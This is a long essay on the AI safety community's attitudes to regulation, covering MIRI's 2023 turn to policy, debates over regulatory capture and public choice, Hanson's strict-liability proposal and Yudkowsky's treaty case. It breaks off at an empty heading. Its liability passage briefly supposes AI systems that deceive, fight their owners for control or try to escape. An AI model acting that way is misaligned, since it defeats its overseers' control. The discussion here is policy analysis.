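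Orpheus16, a LessWrong member who regularly talked to people in AI policy, gave a more specific account in April 2024, in the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. (Maxwell Tabarrok is not the George Mason economist Alex Tabarrok.) Orpheus16 recalled strong "cultural pressures against policy advocacy". People worried about extinction were supposed to belong to a single camp, and Orpheus16 had often seen others use this idea to discourage them from speaking to policymakers or working with outside groups. Orpheus16 then imagined a field that had attracted national security officials instead of "Bay Area libertarians". Its members would assume that the government should decide what happens with AI, and would scold anyone who rashly told venture capitalists about it.

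Orpheus16 saw the pressure but only guessed at its cause. The closest real example of the imagined field is the career of Jason Matheny, who worried about AI early and ran a research agency for the US intelligence services. In 2016 he co-chaired the task force that wrote a national strategic plan for AI, and he later founded a Washington think tank on security and technology. He behaved as Orpheus16 would predict, but a senior official has both access to other officials and more reason to trust them.

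Andrew Critch, who left MIRI for academia in about 2017, wrote in late 2022 that he might have heard people call those who worked on AI governance "delusional" for thinking that countries could coordinate. In his experience, taxi drivers and academics easily understood why AI might be dangerous, and he suspected that the community had been underestimating outsiders for years. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, denied that cooperation with outsiders had ever been taboo, but he thought people should expect by default that the world wouldn't react very sensibly.

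Habryka said the COVID-19 pandemic, the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the commercial success of OpenAI had lowered his hopes for cooperation. FTX and OpenAI were private companies, and FTX's founder had been one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors. Habryka had come to distrust institutions in general because of recent events, and libertarian theory had little to do with it.

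### Barnett's puzzle

Barnett told JWS that he broadly shared these libertarian leanings, but that expecting very few regulations had made little sense to him. He expected governments to regulate frightening new technologies by default, though often thoughtlessly. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark about the "many silent deaths of regulation". Someone who thinks the FDA blocks too many drugs should expect an AI regulator to block too many AI systems.

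JWS attributed two different beliefs to libertarians, that governments won't act and that they will act badly. Public choice supports the second much more than the first. It suggests that officials who fear blame will be too strict with a new technology that alarms the public, and that established firms may want rules that keep newcomers out. Neither is a reason to expect governments to leave a frightening technology alone.

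Distrust of regulators can be a reason to seek regulation. In "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (2022), Scott Alexander wrote that people who wanted to delay AI might campaign for rules because they trusted the government to write good ones, or because they expected burdensome ones that would cripple the industry. He gave Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops and America's on nuclear power as examples of regulation that had stopped an industry. Another post that year openly recommended slowing AI with "stupid regulations", an idea Barnett strongly opposed.

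Fast takeoff would explain much of the puzzle. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture a small team building "a brain in a box in a basement". Officials who fear blame respond to scares and disasters, but such a project would attract no attention until it succeeded, and by then it would be too late to regulate. A person could therefore believe that regulators are too strict with medicines and nuclear plants and still expect them to miss AI completely. But this pessimism comes from a belief about how AI will develop, so someone who trusted regulators but expected a fast takeoff would share it.

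### Reasons that don't require distrust

In the discussion with Critch and Habryka, another participant wrote that the best operations teams in government were much more competent than the rationalists' own. This person admired many people in politics but was nervous about trying to persuade them, because they thought it was easier to convince people that advanced AI would be important than that it would be dangerous. A general who is convinced only that AI will be important may start a weapons programme. The participant's main example was OpenAI, whose founders were worried about AI and at first hoped to make it safer by giving it to everyone.

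Alexander's essay put more weight on the field's ties to AI companies. He imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental campaigners went to the same parties and thought of each other as colleagues. AI safety was like that in 2022, and two of its largest research teams worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, the leading developers. If safety researchers campaigned against those companies, they might lose their influence over how the systems were built. If new rules slowed only the companies that listened to safety researchers, less careful competitors, perhaps in China, would take the lead.

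The argument may be right, but the people who made it had a personal interest in it. A researcher whose salary, friends and access to advanced models come from AI companies will find it easy to believe that campaigning against those companies is counterproductive. Public choice economists explain officials' behaviour by self-interest, and their reasoning applies equally well to safety researchers. If these ties mattered, they would have kept researchers out of politics even if the researchers had thought regulators were excellent.

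Another common explanation was a lack of people and skills. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a longtime LessWrong reader asked why nobody had spent the previous 10 or 15 years preparing slogans, training spokespeople and cultivating political contacts. The reader's model was the Federalist Society, which helped a generation of conservative lawyers into influential positions in American law.

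One respondent said the community had been tiny and consisted mostly of "computer science nerds with no particular talent at talking to people". The respondent added that nobody knew in advance which laws to ask for, so any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. The respondent also said that for 15 years ordinary people had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, and there was no sign that this would change as suddenly as it did when ChatGPT appeared. Another respondent had joined an industry lab largely to advise the people making important decisions, and thought this had worked fairly well.

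The organiser of a volunteer information project was more critical, writing that the movement had many thinkers and few doers, and that the thinkers "had very little faith in the wider info-sphere" and sometimes discouraged outreach. This supports Orpheus16's memory of social pressure, although the distrust was of public debate and not specifically of regulators.

Katja Grace, a researcher who had surveyed AI experts about risk, made fun of her colleagues' priorities in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022). The people in her opening dialogue hope to build a godlike machine that will turn the world into a paradise, but think it unrealistic to get many people to agree not to build a dangerous one. She also listed technologies that societies had restrained, including human cloning. A mathematician might reasonably answer that a nearly impossible problem in mathematics suits them better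 than a nearly impossible one in diplomacy, but that doesn't explain why the field recruited so few diplomats.

### The challenge to ban dangerous virus research

In gain-of-function research, virologists make viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them. In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, someone told people who were hopeful about AI policy to get this research banned first. If they succeeded, they would gain useful experience for the much harder case of AI, and if they failed, "foolish optimists" would lose their illusions sooner. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had made a similar objection to Critch, asking why governments would jointly prevent dangerous AI when they hadn't banned gain-of-function research.

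One of the optimists answered that virus research belonged to the National Institutes of Health, an established agency that disliked outside advice, while AI had no such agency. Officials kept asking what they should do about AI, and the experts gave no answer or disagreed with one another. The optimist thought that when experts broadly agreed on a measure few voters would notice, Congress often passed it.

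Another participant replied that the United States had stopped federal funding for some of this research, then dropped the policy after three years. The participant attributed this to special interests, which usually win because they are very committed to an issue and the public isn't. This is Olson's theory of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, used as a reason to be pessimistic about AI policy. Such a statement would support the third claim, but it comes from one commenter in 2022, many years after MIRI had chosen technical work.

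Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that even an AI disaster might not make governments act sensibly, noting that the American government was still funding risky virus research after a pandemic. In the replies, readers asked how to stop the grant he cited and whether anyone was trying. One wrote, "I'm not aware of anyone working on it really seriously!" Another thought a British campaign group might be active, then found a notice on its website saying its operations were on hold. If hardly anyone had lobbied for a ban, the lack of one is weak evidence of how officials respond to lobbying.

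The United States eventually restricted the research. The virologist Wain-Hobson writes in *Caring, the problem within* that this took 13 years and came from "a most unexpected quarter", an executive order by President Trump. Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed. Biden had already issued his order on AI by then, so the government had not acted first on the supposedly easier problem. Neither order was the worldwide ban the pessimists had in mind, so they haven't been refuted on that point.

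### How wrong the pessimists were

After Biden's order, one member of the effective altruism community estimated that five years earlier he would have given a federal response at least that good about a 1% chance. SammyDMartin, commenting on Barnett's post, wrote that events were at the 98th percentile of some people's expectations for AI governance, but only about the 60th percentile of his own.

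On the pessimists' view, a response at least this good had a 2% chance, compared with 40% on SammyDMartin's. Someone who had put 90% on the pessimistic view and 10% on SammyDMartin's started with odds of 9 to 1. Once the response came, those odds should have become 9 × 2 to 1 × 40, or 18 to 40, which lowers confidence in the pessimistic view to about 31%.

The evidence has since weakened. Harrison Durland, another commenter, worried that governments would delay or water down their plans and then move on to the next crisis. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Others complained that a moratorium had never been on the agenda at the British summit. The pessimists were clearly wrong that governments would pay no attention, but they may yet be right that governments won't do enough.

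SammyDMartin also suggested that the mistake arose because governments that did nothing about AI in 2021 seemed incapable of acting to people who thought it would obviously transform the world. But officials may not have understood the evidence, and they acted once they did. Caplan's critics similarly argued that voters may hold mistaken beliefs because nobody has shown them the argument. If officials were mainly uninformed, staying out of policy helped keep them uninformed.

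ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tested this by talking to legislators. Between late 2024 and May 2025 one of its policy advisers briefed more than 70 of them, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She found that most knew little about AI risk but were willing to discuss it. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Legislators who accept a meeting are probably more interested than their colleagues, and signing a statement is much easier than passing a law. The meetings took place after ChatGPT made AI famous, so they can't show how the same people would have reacted in 2012.

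### What changed in 2023

MIRI's history is the best test of these explanations, because MIRI changed course and gave its reasons soon afterwards. According to MIRI (2024), it worked on building a community from about 2006 to 2012, on the mathematical foundations of safe AI from 2013, and on more practical engineering research from 2017 to 2020. In December 2020 Soares announced that the latest effort had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and explaining its views. In 2023 it prioritised policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

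MIRI's two reasons were that it had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected. An interview with Yudkowsky and his article in *Time* had drawn a surprisingly good response, and senators had taken notes while experts gave their estimates of the chance of doom.

Some invented numbers help separate distrust of regulators from lack of opportunity. Suppose that a campaign has a chance q of getting a law passed, and the law has a chance g of being good. A good law lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points and a bad one raises it by 2. On average, the campaign lowers the risk by

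q × [4g − 2(1 − g)] = q × (6g − 2)

percentage points. It does good only if g is above one third.

| Chance that the law is good | Benefit if the campaign has a 1% chance | Benefit if it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 points | 0.20 points |
| 20% | −0.008 points | −0.16 points |

A higher chance of success makes a policy campaign more attractive to someone with moderate trust in regulators, but less attractive to someone who expects regulators to do more harm than good. If technical research would lower the risk by 0.1 points for the same effort, the person with moderate trust should do research when the campaign has a 1% chance of success and switch to policy when it has a 20% chance. The person who expects more harm than good should never campaign, and should worry more when politicians start to listen.

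MIRI behaved like the moderate, turning to policy when politicians became more receptive. That makes little sense if it had stayed out because it expected any law to be harmful. Losing faith in technical research wasn't enough by itself to move MIRI into policy, since that had happened by the end of 2020, and for two more years MIRI apparently thought a political campaign had almost no chance.

MIRI's low expectations of governments therefore affected its choices, at least in 2021 and 2022. But MIRI mainly underestimated how willing governments were to listen, whereas regulatory capture and blame asymmetry concern what regulators do once they have power. MIRI had also thought an agreement to stop AI would be extremely hard to make and enforce, which would be true even if every official were honest.

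The test isn't perfect, because MIRI also called the response of the public and policymakers "pretty reasonable", so its opinion of their judgement may have improved as well. But it still warned that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to resume AI development, and mentioned Soares's suggestion of enhancing human intelligence instead, partly because officials could judge success more easily. In the comments on the announcement, someone who seems to have worked at MIRI wrote that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they expected a technical solution in time.

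Yudkowsky didn't become much more trusting either. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he wrote that some people, on first hearing of the danger, had suggested not building such systems. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In 2008 he had dismissed plans that needed everyone's cooperation as unworkable. By 2023, the most advanced systems needed huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments could track, and he had run out of alternatives. MIRI considered its own policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

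Fast takeoff explains the timing less well than its prominence in the older documents suggests. If MIRI had avoided politics mainly because there would be too little time, the release of GPT-4 should have discouraged it further, since some of its staff concluded that dangerous AI might need few new ideas or none. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AI with human-level abilities. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 contradicted the picture of AI hidden in a basement. Powerful systems were on sale to the public years before any takeoff, so officials could see them, even though there seemed to be less time.

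Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also worked on policy while expecting little of regulators. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, his former colleague Richard Ngo complained that supporters of AI regulation had hardly thought about how regulatory capture could make AI more dangerous. Kokotajlo replied that he had often raised the subject with Ngo, had probably called capture the most likely outcome, and had seriously questioned whether their work was helping. He still supported carefully chosen rules, such as requiring companies to report what their systems could do.

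Lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation, because some governments were regulating AI before ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with catastrophic risks, lobbied for the European law to cover general-purpose systems. Few other groups joined it, perhaps because the early drafts dealt mostly with uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which seemed to have little to do with extinction.

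Low expectations also left the field with few proposals ready. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* reports that none of the five to ten people asked had thought about a ban, though some knew about policy and had considered other ways it could reduce the risk. This was probably because a ban had no political support. Such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since politicians are unlikely to support a law that nobody has written.

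By 2024 MIRI was openly trying to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development, but much of the field still preferred research. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that three people did research on American AI governance for every one who did advocacy, and he wanted the ratio reversed. The estimate depends on who counts as an advocate, and Green-Lowe had an interest in the conclusion because he was asking donors to support more advocacy.

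He set out to answer three reasons for delay: uncertainty about which laws would help, inexperience in politics, and a shortage of senior politicians in the movement. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on what policies to pursue. In 2023 he tentatively endorsed several. An organisation that depended on such funders would have struggled to hire lobbyists before then, whatever its staff thought of regulators.

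## How public choice is used for and against regulating AI

People who lobbied for AI laws in 2024 faced the public choice objection that officials would use the new powers for their own purposes. Maxwell Tabarrok made this objection bluntly that April in "AI Regulation is Unsafe". Several people who replied shared his low opinion of governments but still wanted the laws.

### What officials would do with the power

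Tabarrok thinks officials respond to the next election and to their own country's voters. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations, so he expects officials to neglect the risk, as they neglect public debt and climate change. But he expects them to protect organised groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions from AI. At congressional hearings in 2023, senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. One senator reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

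As Muehlhauser had pointed out, officials have more reason to prevent a catastrophe that could happen soon, because it would kill them too. In the LessWrong comments on Tabarrok's post, Seth Herd wrote that very few people in government understood the argument for worrying about extinction, so nobody yet knew how officials would react to it.

Tabarrok's best evidence is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. He treats the environmental movement of the 1970s as the most that AI safety lobbyists could hope for, because it won powerful laws that bound even the federal government. Yet oil and gas projects now have exemptions from the act that solar and wind farms lack, and the paperwork hurts a small clean-energy company much more than it hurts Shell. Many AI safety proposals would require similar permits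 for models.

The commenter tlevin, who mentioned a libertarian past, replied on the EA Forum that this shows only that governments regulate badly by default. To show that campaigning for a particular AI law does harm, tlevin argued, Tabarrok would need evidence that the environmental act is more typical than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals. tlevin's list of successes also includes the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Hirshleifer considered badly aimed. Neither tlevin nor Tabarrok counted cases. Tabarrok answered that even a well-chosen campaign has side effects, because politicians who learn to fear AI may use that fear to justify rules the campaigners never wanted.

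Another commenter, Mjreard, thought Tabarrok should have judged what the best campaigners added to a policy area rather than the policy area as a whole. Germany's support for solar research in the early 2000s did a great deal of good, and the people who pushed for it didn't have to support restrictions on nuclear power. Without them, Germany would have had the same bad energy policies and less solar research. Mjreard described AI safety campaigners as an expert interest group competing with more selfish ones. Under Olson's theory, such a group has some hope, because small, committed groups have an advantage over a scattered public. Tabarrok called Mjreard's reply fair but repeated his warning about side effects.

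In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn imagined how an AI regulator might fail. In one story, an engineer on a company's safety team suspects that a new model has undiscovered dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to work instead on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos or piercings, because the regulator won't approve it otherwise. In another, the regulator approves large computing requests from military contractors and leading AI companies, whose applications fit its forms, but refuses a small group that wants to study how models work inside. One member of the group can't understand this, since Congress created the agency to reduce the risk of extinction. His colleague tells him he would never assume that an AI will pursue a goal just because its makers intended it to.

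The other two stories concern stricter laws. In one, a frightening film leads the United States to shut down its AI companies, and the researchers move to countries that care less about safety. In the other, models above a certain size need a licence, so the free ones disappear and everyone has to rent AI from a few giant companies, which soon dominate the economy. 1a3orn presents these as illustrations of common patterns and says that some of them exclude each other. They are useful as a checklist for reviewing a bill, but they don't show how often each failure happens. A LessWrong post called *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* adds that companies may present a new and more dangerous model as a small update to avoid costly approval, much as Boeing did with its 737 MAX airliner.

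### An agency with time on its hands

*The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, uses SB 1047 as its example, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that year. The version Ball examined would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certificates from the developers of the most expensive models. Ball asked what the division's staff would do all day if no catastrophe came. He argued that they would want to prove their value, and that sooner or later somebody powerful would ask them for help.

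He imagined parents using AI to teach their children at home while state schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions complain to legislators, who control the division's budget. The division has no authority over education, but it regulates the models the parents are using. Its staff re-examine the developer's certificate, which promises "reasonable" assurance of safety by standards that experts dispute, and decide it is inadequate. The division sends the developer a letter, perhaps followed by a lawsuit, and the grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers.

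This story combines Niskanen's budget-seeking officials with Olson's well-organised lobby, and is convincing partly because nobody in it behaves badly. It also depends on two features of the bill that legislators could change. The safety standard was vague, and the division could decide how much computing power brought a modified model under its authority. An agency with a precise standard and a threshold fixed by law would have less to offer the unions.

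One of Ball's readers shared his worries but preferred a minimal law now. The reader expected a scandal sooner or later, such as a teacher using AI to cover up abuse. An existing agency would make small concessions to look useful, but a legislature without one would write a new law during the panic, and that law would probably be broader and worse.

Other critics use Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. The venture capital firm a16z casts people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and companies that use those fears to win protection from competitors as the bootleggers. Its example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which left the banks that were "too big to fail" much larger. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar case while accepting that many safety campaigners are sincere. The same reasoning applies to a16z, which may gain from opposing new rules because it invests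 in young AI companies that would find them more expensive than Google would.

### Looking for the market failure

In 2026 hundreds of economists, AI researchers and people in the industry signed a statement that AI could cause large-scale job losses and that policymakers must "act now" to understand and steer it. John Cochrane, the economist who blamed bad incentives for the FDA's record, thinks economists have forgotten their own method. On the Cato Institute's podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, he said that anyone who wants to regulate should first identify a market failure, show that a regulation could fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He thought the statement did none of this.

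Cochrane was also suspicious of signatories from AI companies. A company may spend $100 billion on a model that loses half its value in about six months, so it has a strong interest in keeping competitors from building on its ideas. Two of the signatories wanted a regulator to approve AI models before release, as the FDA does with drugs. Cochrane expected such a regulator to begin by asking a chatbot who won the 2020 election. He had argued in 2024 that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy" (quoted in Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*).

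Cochrane's demand that regulators identify a market failure is a good reply to a statement about jobs, because workers have adapted to many earlier machines. It is a weaker reply to people who fear extinction, because a company that risks everyone's life is creating a negative externality (a harm to outsiders), which is the standard example of a market failure. Even Tabarrok agrees that private AI development has large negative externalities. Cochrane would rather fix problems as they appear, and points out that flying became safe even though no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps on his aeroplane. But this approach requires survivors who can learn from accidents, as aircraft designers could from crashes, so it would not work for an AI accident that killed everyone.

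George Mason's economists don't agree about this either. Tyler Cowen signed the statement that Cochrane was criticising.

### Governments that race

Tabarrok also fears that governments will build dangerous AI themselves. They tightly controlled civilian nuclear power while racing each other to make nuclear weapons, and he expects them to restrict private AI while adding AI to their armies and police forces. AI could then progress more slowly overall but faster in its most dangerous uses.

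Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, blames the safety movement's own lobbying for this danger. The movement told software entrepreneurs that AI would be enormously powerful, and some of them founded the companies it now wants to restrain. DeepMind's founder met his first investor, Peter Thiel, at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky's arguments inspired OpenAI's founders. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their publicity campaign might speed up AI. Both said it might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. He expects officials to react as the entrepreneurs did. If campaigners convince the American government that AI is too important to leave to companies, it will pay for military research, as he thinks it has done with every powerful new technology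 for a century.

That record has exceptions, such as President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme, although the Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning such weapons and secretly went on making them. David Mathers, another of Tabarrok's readers, objected that government involvement in AI doesn't rise or fall as a whole. A state can leave companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so a law that restrains companies need not make it spend more. Since companies do much of the basic research, slowing them should slow the military too. Mathers also doubted that governments ignore safety, because a member of President Biden's cabinet had asked for Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, to take a senior post at the new US AI safety institute.

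Mathers is right about the effects of a law once it passes, but Landau-Taylor is more concerned with what legislators hear beforehand. A campaign that tells officials AI will be immensely powerful could start an arms race, even if the resulting law would have slowed one. Convincing them that they couldn't control such an AI instead gives them a reason not to build it.

Landau-Taylor also rejects the usual argument for buying time. He thinks American government has grown less competent since Eisenhower, so a ten-year delay would leave the decision to worse officials. He advises people who fear AI to improve institutions in general. He considers Yudkowsky's proposed ban impractical and dangerous to liberty, but admits that it would at least help if all of Yudkowsky's assumptions were true.

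### Whether companies look further ahead

Governments' short time horizons matter less if companies are no more far-sighted. A LessWrong commenter, cousin_it, asked whether Tabarrok really wanted to entrust humanity's survival to companies that care about next quarter's profits. Tabarrok replied that companies take account of the distant future because it affects the prices of what they own. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell.

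The farmer protects the soil because he owns it, but a company's share price reflects future harm to the company and not harm to everyone else. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of a disaster that would wipe out the firm and cost the world $100 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion for its shareholders and about $1 trillion for everyone else, so the share price reflects only about a hundredth of the expected harm. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but he doubts that governments can reliably improve them.

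In a second reply, cousin_it argued that the point about departing politicians proves too much. If elected officials cared only about themselves, they would always obey the highest bidder, and democracy would be useless. Democracy works to the extent that voters choose people who represent their interests, including their interest in what happens after the next election.

### The same distrust, opposite verdicts

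Daniel Kokotajlo was frustrated that Tabarrok seemed to think supporters of AI laws had never heard of regulatory capture. He summed up their view as "regulation often sucks or misfires, but we have to try", because the world would be in even more danger without it. People who agree about regulators can still disagree about whether to pass an AI law.

Suppose that a proposed law has a 20% chance of working. Otherwise it raises the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, perhaps by protecting a reckless company from more careful competitors. If the law lowers the risk by b points when it works, then on average it lowers the risk by

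0.2 × b − 0.8 × 5 = 0.2b − 4

points. The law is worth passing only if b is above 20. The last column of the table gives the chance of working at which the law would neither raise nor lower the risk on average.

| Fall in risk if the law works | Average effect of passing it | Chance of working needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | Risk falls by 4 points | 11% |
| 10 points | Risk rises by 2 points | 33% |
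| 5 points | Risk rises by 3 points | 50% |

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 80% can believe that a law would cut it by 40 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 10% can expect a cut of at most 10. The second person therefore needs about three times as much confidence in regulators to support the same law, so we can't predict from a person's opinion of government alone whether they will want to regulate AI.

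Richard Ngo thought this difference was splitting the movement. People who put the risk at 10% had been natural allies of those who put it above 80%. But he feared that the strict laws the second group wanted might lead to totalitarianism, or give control of AI to governments that were worse than companies at making it safe. He quoted the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's advice that people who think everything is doomed should avoid making a mess. If they are right, humanity will probably lose whatever they do, so they should think mainly about the case in which they are wrong.

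The value of this advice depends on how much the pessimists expect to achieve. Suppose a pessimist gives the table's first row a 90% chance and the last row a 10% chance. On average, the law still lowers the risk by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3, or 3.3 points. But if the pessimist expects it to lower the risk by only 0.2 points in the first case, the average becomes 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 3, which means the law raises the risk by 0.12 points. Garrabrant's warning is therefore more of a problem for MIRI, which thought its own policy work very unlikely to succeed, than for Kokotajlo, who compared regulation to surgery on a patient likely to die without it.

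Matthew Barnett also considered the deaths that AI might prevent if it were not delayed. About 0.7% of the world's people died each year before the pandemic. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to benefit people now alive. The required reduction would be smaller if AI prevented only some of the deaths. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of human-level AI would improve the odds by ten percentage points or more. Barnett found it hard to believe that any policy could do so much, because he put the whole risk at not much above 10%. He mentioned public choice among his reasons for opposing very strong controls, but his disagreement with Kokotajlo here was about AI, not public choice.

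### Rules that are harder to capture

When Ngo complained that capture was neglected, Orpheus16 replied that nearly all the AI policy people they regularly talked to had thought about it and could name the obvious dangers. Ngo accepted this but wanted papers, or at least blog posts, about it. A later EA Forum post, *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, repeats the complaint that effective altruists rarely discuss the political economy of AI.

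The proposals that try to resist capture mostly give officials fewer decisions to make. At a minimum, Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that none of them could run a secret project. They would also have to publish what goals and limits their AIs are supposed to have and why they believe the AIs have them, so that outside experts could see if the reasons were poor. Officials wouldn't have to approve anything under these rules, so they would have no approvals to trade for jobs. Leaver's electricity commissioners went easy on companies because most of the complaints came from the companies, and public reports would let scientists and journalists complain too.

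Under light regulation, companies would still write their own reports. The EA Forum post *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* warns that a company required to publish and follow a safety plan may choose one with no real commitments. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps because employees can see whether a report is true. The post also considers whether weak laws lead to strong ones or make politicians feel that they have done enough, and finds examples of both.

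Kokotajlo thought a complete pause would be harder for companies to corrupt than a detailed set of rules. He feared a selective pause that spared the largest companies, and said this was part of why he had left OpenAI. But he didn't expect a pause, because he thought the companies were too powerful. His most ambitious proposal, a single United Nations project in which member countries vote on each major training run, would give officials many decisions worth lobbying over.

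Hanson designed his alternative for people who can't agree how dangerous AI is. In *Foom Liability* (2023) he looked for a policy that would do a lot of good if a sudden takeoff is likely and little harm if it isn't. He proposed strict liability, which makes AI owners pay for harm even if they were careful, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers. They would need insurance to prove that they could pay. The damages would be

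D = (M + H) × Fᴺ,

where H is the harm done, M and F are numbers set by law, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include an AI that improves itself, deceives people on purpose, fights its owners for control or steals.

If M is $10 million, F is 2 and an AI does $1 million of harm, the owner owes $11 million with no warning signs, $88 million with three and about $2.8 billion with all eight. Hanson later added that the victims shouldn't receive most of the extra money.

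In the LessWrong discussion of the proposal, a reader objected that people can sue only over harm that has already happened, and nobody can sue after extinction. Another reader pointed to Hanson's answer that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, in which an AI tries to deceive or escape its owners and fails. Companies that pay heavily for near misses will work to prevent the disaster itself. This argument depends on near misses happening before a disaster. Yudkowsky has always doubted that they would, but he said the proposal could help if countries enforced it worldwide.

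*Foom Liability*, a LessWrong reply to Hanson's post of the same name, suggests making the most ambitious AI companies insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its writer at first thought Hanson's idea amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to any likely pause, because whoever has to pay for a disaster has more reason to study the risk than a politician does. On AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains a similar plan to let people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

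Existing law would do less than strict liability. After a car crash, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether it was reasonable to drive such a heavy car. According to an article from LawAI, a legal research institute, courts are likely to ask similarly narrow questions about AI companies, such as whether they followed normal safety practices. They probably wouldn't ask whether anyone should have built the system at all, a question that strict liability makes unnecessary.

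Courts are harder to capture than agencies in some ways. A judge doesn't depend on the AI industry for a budget, and a victim's lawyer earns money by finding harm that an official might prefer to ignore. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, recommends leaving new technologies to general law and the courts, partly because of regulatory capture. But legislatures decide how much liability companies face, and industries can lobby for limits. Congress capped the liability of American nuclear power companies in 1957, when the industry was beginning.

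*Radical Optionality* proposes a middle course, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but collect information and train staff so they can regulate well if they have to. This would make a badly written law after a scandal less likely, but it would also create an expert agency with little to do, like the one at the start of Ball's story.

### Yudkowsky's case for law

Yudkowsky published his fullest defence of regulation on 13 April 2026. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* begins with a line from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky read it as a child and concluded that government is violence. He still thinks laws rest on force, but he now gives more weight to whether people can predict and avoid that force. In a well-run country, for example, people know they can avoid it by paying their taxes.

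He wants a treaty requiring the expensive chips used for advanced AI to be kept in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unsupervised data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. He thinks banning advanced AI work in one city or country would achieve little, because a superintelligence built elsewhere would still kill the people who live under the ban.

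In Yudkowsky's general politics, who should regulate a product depends on whom it could harm. If it endangers only customers who understand the risk, the decision belongs to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities or countries should decide, and if it could kill people on the other side of the planet, it needs a treaty. Hanson's 1996 label proposal made a similar exception for harm to others. Someone can therefore want the FDA to stop blocking drugs and also want a worldwide ban on superintelligence without having changed their mind about regulators.

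But Yudkowsky had changed his mind a little. When supporters of a proposed American ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that an AI in another country would be just as dangerous. They later added limits on chip exports. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and wrote that politicians are sometimes "a lot more sensible" than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to believe decades earlier. This is some of the best evidence of where his distrust came from, and he doesn't mention George Mason.

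Both sides use nuclear weapons as an example. Tabarrok cites the arms race. Yudkowsky argues that rival governments kept most countries from getting the bomb without the world dictatorship that some people in the 1940s thought necessary. Both descriptions are accurate, but nine countries have the bomb, and by Yudkowsky's own reasoning, a ban on superintelligence would fail if nine countries ignored it.

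A Russian reader questioned the idea of predictable force, writing that some laws in Russia are so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish anyone they choose. A year earlier, Landau-Taylor had a related worry about democracies. He expected the supervisors of a global ban to ask for more and more surveillance powers, because smaller computers become dangerous as AI methods improve. Yudkowsky responds to fears of tyranny by arguing that hardly anyone wants to smuggle chips and build a secret data centre, so most people would never notice the law. That is true of today's enormous data centres, but it would be less true if a dangerous system could run on a home computer.

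### Changing the politicians

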